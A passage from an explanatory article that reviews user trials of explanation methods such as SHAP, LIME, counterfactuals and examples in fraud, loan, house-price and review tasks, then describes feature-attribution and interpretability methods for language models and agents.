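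The results for accuracy and confidence are odds ratios relative to having no explanation. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the odds double. Clarity has no such control, so its ratios are relative to the average explanation:

| How unknown features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| with zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| with averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
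| with uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| from background records (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| from background data, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| from counterfactuals found by DiCE | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| from records with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The marginal version, which is closest to what standard SHAP software computes, had the lowest ratio, 0.76, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

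The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the best version's odds ratio of 1.19 would raise this to about 83%. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from 77% to 87%, which ranges from a meaningful loss of accuracy to a large gain.

The explanations did not save time either. A typical review took 16% longer with the zero-filled version, 11% longer with the version that used uniformly random values, and 0% to 6% longer with the others. The professionals were about 12% faster than the other participants but no more accurate, although most of the data sets were outside their field.

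The fraud-detection company Feedzai took part in all three studies, and Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro are authors of all three, so the studies are not independent replications. Commercial bias is an unlikely explanation for the mostly disappointing results, though, because a seller of such software would hope for better ones.

### More confidence without more accuracy

The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, with no gain in accuracy. If people felt strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, for example, that share would rise to about 51%.

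The study's abstract reports that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but it would be more accurate to say that some versions of SHAP raise confidence. Although all eight ratios are above 1, the increase is clear only for the conditional, counterfactual and average-filled versions. The ratio of 1.30 for records with a chosen range of outputs is borderline. The other four ratios are compatible with no effect, and uniformly random values produced almost no change.

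This result is more worrying because the two versions that raised participants' confidence the most were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first, even by their own definitions. The neural networks used to approximate the Shapley values found the correct top feature in 80% to 90% of cases for six of the versions, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one.

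Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Their data fit this concern. When the model's score was further from the truth, participants were much less likely to be right (an odds ratio of 0.19) but only somewhat less confident (0.80). But cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people to judge on their own. To show that explanations *cause* automation bias, a trial has to find that people accept more wrong predictions when they see explanations, not just that they are more confident.

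### Metrics that did not predict people's ratings

Developers often choose between explanation methods by calculating quality metrics, which takes far fewer resources than a trial. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard metrics was positively associated with how clear people found an explanation or how confident it made them.

Zero-filled SHAP did best on a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, but participants found it the least clear. The version that used records with a chosen range of outputs did best on sparsity, which means concentrating the scores on few features, and on an insertion test, which adds features back in order of importance. Participants rated it the second least clear. Sparser explanations were also associated with lower confidence, although developers generally assume that people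 prefer a short list of reasons.

The metrics are still useful, since a deletion test is a reasonable way to check that software has identified features the model relies on. But a developer who wants an explanation that people find clear has to ask people. Clarity is also not enough, because the clearest version, with a ratio of 1.52, did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Four kinds of explanation for the same loans

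The fraud trials compared different ways of scoring features. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared feature scores with other kinds of explanation. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to approve or refuse loan requests with 11 features. Each person belonged to one of six groups of 48:

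| Group | What participants saw in addition to the request |
|---|---|
| No AI | nothing |
| AI only | the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83% |
| Examples | the same, and the three most similar past requests |
| Feature importance | the same, and SHAP values |
| Rules | the same, and a rule (an "anchor") that is nearly always enough for the prediction |
| Counterfactuals | the same, and three changed requests from DiCE |

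Participants practised on eight requests with feedback and then decided eight more without it. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. To see whether people would follow bad advice, Cau and Spano chose requests so that the model was wrong on three out of eight.

No kind of explanation improved accuracy at the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance (*p* < 0.01). The odds ratio was 1.40 for feature importance (*p* = 0.035) and 1.48 for counterfactuals (*p* = 0.015). The study's abstract nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature-based explanations did not, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

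The case for counterfactuals comes from a later analysis that separated correct from wrong predictions. Its coefficients suggest that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when the model was right. If so, counterfactuals helped people catch the model's errors, which is the main reason to have a person check its decisions.

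This evidence is promising but fragile. Cau and Spano did not plan the comparison in advance, and everyone decided the same eight requests, so the effect depends on three loans and might have been different with another three. Cau and Spano also describe earlier work in which people followed wrong predictions more with feature importance in one study and more with examples in another.

The model's stated confidence had a much larger effect than any explanation. The odds that people agreed with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the model's confidence was high. In this set of requests, half of the high-confidence predictions were wrong, compared with a quarter of the low-confidence ones, so people relied more on the less accurate predictions. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the requests.

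Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP values. They ranked the loan details as the most important information for their decisions, the explanation second and the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. Cau and Spano had also expected explanations to work better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks, but found no difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.78) or in how difficult people found the decisions (*p* = 0.47). The participants all had little experience with loans, and loan officers may behave differently.

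### House prices: ranges and adjusted examples

Röber and colleagues' house-price trial with 236 people had three parts. In the first, participants saw ten facts about a Dutch house and a model's estimate of its price, and gave their own estimate. Depending on their group, they also saw SHAP values, a single counterfactual, a counterfactual with ranges, or nothing more. The table gives the change in their error compared with the group without explanations, in standard deviations after the researchers had transformed the errors to make them less skewed:

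| Explanation | Change in error | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Counterfactual with ranges | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

The largest effect is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ranges had a statistically significant effect and single counterfactuals did not, but the difference between the two effects is small.

In the second part, participants saw only the facts about a house and guessed both its price and the model's estimate. No group did better than the others at either. The explanations in the first part may have helped participants judge the houses they saw then, but did not help them predict the model's estimates later.

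In the third part, participants chose for each house whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The group that had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts, because people in every group then mostly chose the model.

Relying more on the model was reasonable in this trial, because people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's quality, so it is unknown whether the ranges would also have led people to trust a bad model.

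Zhang and colleagues tested their adjusted comparables with 330 people. An adjusted comparable starts from a similar real case and adds or subtracts an amount for each difference. Participants estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. One group saw similar cases without adjustments. A second group also saw a linear regression, a third saw all the differences adjusted in one step, and a fourth saw the adjustments step by step.

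People with step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (*p* < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (*p* = 0.0008). Because a narrow range is only useful if it is close to the true value, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability that each person's range implied for the true value. The step-by-step group did best on this too. Regression and one-step adjustments brought no clear improvement over plain examples. Errors fell when people saw two similar cases instead of one, but rose again when they saw four instead of three.

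Participants may have done better without understanding the model any better. The adjusted prices were closer to the true prices than those from the other methods, so participants could improve by copying them. In an earlier test with 25 students, one described checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the suggested price. Another stopped opening the detailed steps after a few convincing practice cases. Such shortcuts save effort while the prices are good, but they can also lead to automation bias.

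All four groups saw examples, so the trial does not show whether examples are better than SHAP values, counterfactuals or no explanation. The groups performed differently, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to use did not differ significantly.

### When random highlights help too

In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw two similar reviews. Others saw the review with words highlighted according to LIME, and a third group saw it with randomly chosen words highlighted. Each kind of help improved accuracy compared with having none:

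| Help | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random highlights | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights contain no information about the model, yet they produced a gain 70% as large as LIME's. They may have made people read more slowly or look at words they would otherwise have skipped. In a trial that compared LIME only with plain text, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from LIME. LIME's advantage over random highlights is about 3 points, and the two intervals overlap.

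A sham explanation serves the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial. Of the other trials described here, only the one by Amarasinghe and colleagues included sham explanations, and it found no benefit from the real ones. The loan and house-price trials had no shams, so some of the improvements in them could come from having something extra to look at. A good trial of an explanation needs at least four conditions: the data alone, the data with the prediction, a sham explanation and the real one.

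Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. This person knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of features. If they know that the refused applicant has low income, high debt and long tenure, the SHAP values −16, −6 and +5 tell them nothing more about whether that applicant will repay. An explanation can therefore improve decisions only when people don't fully use the information they already have.

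This suggests a cheap check before any trial of explanations, which is to have a few people do the task without them and compare their decisions with the best that the data allow:

$$\text{room for improvement}=R_X-R_H$$

*R<sub>X</sub>* is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees all the features, and *R<sub>H</sub>* is the performance of the same decision-maker who sees only the people's decisions. For the hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, which left plenty of room for help. In a second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. They needed little help, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

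Explanations may not improve decisions even when there is room for improvement. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Results by task

Many researchers test explanations by asking people to predict the model's output because this is easy to measure, but people rarely have to do this in their jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting the model's output did not show whether explanations would help people with the real task.

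None of these trials tested whether people can use an explanation to find recourse. Choudhury and colleagues came closest in their interviews about refused loans, but they asked people to choose between changes that would all have secured the loan. A direct test would be to give refused applicants a SHAP chart or a counterfactual, ask what they would change, and run the model on the revised application.

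| Task | Feature importance | Counterfactuals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | no gain from SHAP (Röber and colleagues) | no gain, with or without ranges (Röber and colleagues) | not tested |
| Deciding well | better than the score alone but worse than the data alone (Jesus and colleagues); no reliable gain in two later trials (Amarasinghe and colleagues; Oliveira e Silva and colleagues); LIME slightly ahead of random highlights (Guo and colleagues) | small gain with ranges (Röber and colleagues); possible gain for loans, about the same as for SHAP (Cau and Spano) | gain for hotel reviews, about the same as for random highlights (Guo and colleagues); step-by-step adjustments better than plain examples (Zhang and colleagues) |
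| Catching the model's errors | no clear gain for loans (Cau and Spano) | possible gain, based on three loans (Cau and Spano) | no clear gain for loans (Cau and Spano) |
| Finding recourse | not tested | not tested | not tested |

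## Feature importance for large language models

A large language model takes a prompt and returns text. LIME and SHAP need a list of features and a numeric output, so the software has to create both before it can score the features. Text classifiers are easier to explain because they already return a probability for each label.

Suppose the lender runs a chatbot that answers questions using passages from the lender's files. The refused applicant asks, "Do I qualify for a loan?" and the chatbot answers "No". An importance score for each passage would show which passages the answer depended on.

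### Turning text into features and numbers

The features can be words, sentences or whole passages. Larger pieces take less computation to score and are easier to read, but their scores don't show which words mattered. Instructions that appear in every prompt can stay fixed and get no score.

The software removes a piece of text by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask marker or text from another language model. This choice has the same effect as the choice of background data in SHAP. Deleting a single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example when "not" is removed from "we do not lend to people with high debt".

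The output has to become a number too. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can measure how likely the original answer is after the prompt changes:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x\big)$$

Here *x* is the altered prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token *t* of the original answer, *y<sub><t</sub>* are the tokens before it, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer.

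Many commercial models return only text, so the software has to request a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of measuring this similarity. Some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and one uses a separate model to judge whether one text logically implies the other. A crude measure could miss the difference between "You qualify for the loan" and "You do not qualify for the loan" because they share most of their words, but a test of implication should catch it.

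Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities when they are available. When they are not, the closest substitute in their tests was BERTScore, which compares learned representations of the words. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, the BERTScore explanations seemed faithful to significantly more people than the probability-based ones did. The survey measured impressions, so it doesn't show which explanations were more accurate.

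### Three passages and eight calls

The chatbot's prompt contains three passages:

- **Rule:** "We refuse applicants with high debt."
- **Debt:** "The applicant's debt is high."
- **Tenure:** "The applicant has had the same job for years."

With invented probabilities for the answer "No", the eight possible prompts give:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| rule | 0.40 |
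| debt | 0.50 |
| tenure | 0.30 |
| rule, debt | 0.98 |
| rule, tenure | 0.30 |
| debt, tenure | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.88 |

Averaging each passage's contribution over all the orders in which the passages can be added to the prompt gives Shapley values of +0.24 for the rule, +0.34 for the debt and −0.10 for the tenure. These add up to 0.48, the difference between the model's output with the full prompt and its output with the empty one.

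Another method, called leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time from the full prompt and needs only four calls. The passages score +0.48, +0.58 and −0.10, which add up to 0.96, twice the actual difference. The total is too large because the rule has no effect unless the prompt also mentions the debt, so leave-one-out assigns each of those two passages their full joint effect.

When information is repeated, leave-one-out makes the opposite error and gives it too little credit, as permutation importance does. If a fourth passage also said that the debt was high, leave-one-out would give both copies a score of zero, while Shapley values would give 0.13 to each copy and 0.32 to the rule. This matters for chatbots that look up their answers, because search results often repeat each other.

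The disadvantage of exact Shapley values is still how much computation they require. With 20 passages, they need 1,048,576 model calls, so explaining a single answer would take 12 days at one second per call.

### Scoring large pieces before small ones

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's default method for text in 2024, makes fewer calls to the model by dividing the prompt into clusters of tokens and giving every token in a cluster the same score. It produces a separate set of scores for each token of the answer, so someone who wants to explain the whole answer has to add the sets together.

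MExGen, the framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose, follows the structure of the text. It scores passages or sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into smaller pieces and scores again. Two of its scoring methods keep the number of calls proportional to the number of pieces:

- **C-LIME** fits a linear model, as LIME does, but uses far fewer altered copies and changes only a few pieces in each.
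- **L-SHAP** averages over groups as SHAP does, but alters only pieces close to the one it is scoring.

With ten altered copies of each piece of text, C-LIME needs 200 calls to score 20 passages. If each passage has ten sentences, scoring all 200 sentences at once would take 2,000 calls. Splitting only the top two passages into sentences leaves 38 pieces to score in the second round, which takes 380 more calls, for a total of 580.

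These shortcuts have drawbacks. If the lender's rule is at the start of a long prompt and the applicant's debt is at the end, L-SHAP never removes both together, so it counts their joint effect twice, as leave-one-out does. Splitting only the highest-scoring passages can also miss an important sentence in a low-scoring passage.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the methods by deleting the top-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how much the output score changed. Higher values in this table are better:

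| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

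C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP by more than a third on DistilBart, but by only 3% to 7% on the other two models. Even leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five tests. The largest model tested has 20 billion parameters, so results for current models could differ.

### Library support in 2024

As of 2024, no mainstream library did everything a lender would need to explain a long answer from a commercial model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PartitionSHAP and Captum with MExGen:

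| Software | Long prompts | Long answers | Models that return only text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP (SHAP package) | yes | partly | yes |
| Captum | no | yes | no |
| MExGen | yes | yes | yes |

Most of these researchers work at IBM, and their own framework is the only one with a "yes" in every column, much as in IBM's 2019 comparison of toolkits. Captum lets users choose the pieces of the prompt but needs the model's probabilities. The libraries may have changed since, so developers choosing one should check the current documentation.

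### Proxy models that detect interactions

Another way to reduce calls to the language model is to train a model that takes little compute to imitate how the language model responds to deletions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) fits boosted trees to the outputs for a sample of altered prompts, then searches the trees for important combinations of features. It reconstructed language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately, and needed a tenth as many model calls as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

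The interaction between features *i* and *j*, when the features in group *S* are also present, is

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

For the rule and the debt with nothing else in the prompt, this is 0.98 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.48, and it is the same when the tenure passage is present. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions both average this quantity over the possible groups, but Banzhaf interactions give every group the same weight. Both give 0.48 here, which shows that the two passages work together, a fact that the passages' separate scores of 0.24 and 0.34 do not show.

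Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, propose a faster and more accurate method called ProxySHAP:

1. Delete random groups of features and record the model's output for each altered input.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which features are present.
3. Calculate the interactions exactly from the trees, which needs no further model calls.
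4. If it helps, estimate a correction from the trees' errors on the sampled inputs.

The correction adds random error that grows with the number of features, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. In a test with about 60 to 72 features on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

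Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a version of KernelSHAP for interactions, often by several orders of magnitude. The data sets include tables, images and graphs as well as text, so the result is not specific to language models. For many of the tables, the model being explained was made of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based proxy, but ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model.

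### CafGa: letting people group the text

Automatic methods can split a prompt in places where no reader would. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users mark the pieces themselves and then scores them with KernelSHAP. In one example, a language model correctly decided not to recommend a restaurant to someone who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right part of the review. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores showed that the model had used the information that the restaurant serves only steak tartare. The tool's fidelity score, based on deletion and insertion tests, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

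CafGa works with models that return only text. It requests ten responses to each altered prompt and uses the share that meet a condition, such as containing "no", as the probability. With ten responses, this estimate is typically off by 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. For a prompt split into 20 pieces, KernelSHAP's usual limit is 2,088 altered prompts, which would require 20,880 responses. CafGa's interactive version uses fewer to shorten the wait.

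Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. Ten people, six of them experienced in machine learning, first used it to explain answers in five kinds of task, including reviews, questions about a text and prompts that contained errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 on average and the novices rated it 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3).

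Four other people, all of whom work with AI, then compared these explanations with automatic ones for the same answers and chose the most helpful:

| Who or what grouped the text | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| People using CafGa | 64% |
| MExGen | 28% |
| PartitionSHAP | 8% |

People's groupings did best on questions that required combining several facts, winning 75% of the comparisons. They tied with PartitionSHAP on the prompts with errors.

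The four judges each saw ten sets of explanations, so they made at most 40 choices. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for the 64% would be about 49% to 77%. That is still well above the third expected from random choice, but four people's preferences are weak evidence about users in general. The judges also rated helpfulness without having to use the explanations for anything, such as finding a model's mistakes.

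Letting users choose the pieces risks confirmation bias, because they can keep regrouping the text until the explanation matches what they expected. CafGa shows the fidelity score to discourage this. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that using the score as a check is partly circular, since the explanation and the test both work by removing text.

### What passage scores leave out

Passage scores can show that an answer depended on part of the prompt. If the chatbot says it relied on the applicant's file but gives the same answer without it, the lender has reason to doubt the chatbot's account. However, a score may also be near zero because another passage contains the same fact or because the model learned it in training, which influence functions can be used to investigate. A high score does not show that the passage is true or that the model interpreted it correctly.

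The scores are even harder to interpret for an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a database search. Suppose an agent opens the applicant's file, writes a note that the debt is high and later recommends a refusal. If the software deletes the file's text only at the last step, the note remains and the recommendation stays the same, so the file gets a score of zero even though the recommendation depended on it. If the software deletes the text at the start, the agent may look for the information elsewhere and take different steps. The software then has to rerun the whole task for each altered prompt, and the scores still don't explain why the agent chose those steps.

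Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a neural network. Researchers look for parts of the network's internal state that represent a concept, then change those parts to test whether they affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with SHAP and LIME, which identify the inputs that matter but not how the model processes them. Mechanistic methods are resource-intensive, and their explanations are often incomplete. Most methods for tracing a computation explain only one token at a time, so they cannot yet account for an agent's long series of steps.

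Some people in finance are already interested in this approach. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two analysts at Barclays, describes a monitor that reads a model's internal state before each step and predicts whether the agent needs a tool. They discussed it in October 2026 on a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos). The monitor was right 75.3% of the time for one model and 71.4% for another, on data in which about half the steps needed a tool. A simpler classifier that read the raw internal state was more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer a version that breaks the state into labelled features a reviewer can inspect. Some of the labels are vague, such as "numbers and numerical data". For one model, removing the ten most important features changed the monitor's prediction in four of ten cases, but Tatsat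 and Shater did not test whether it would also change what the agent did.
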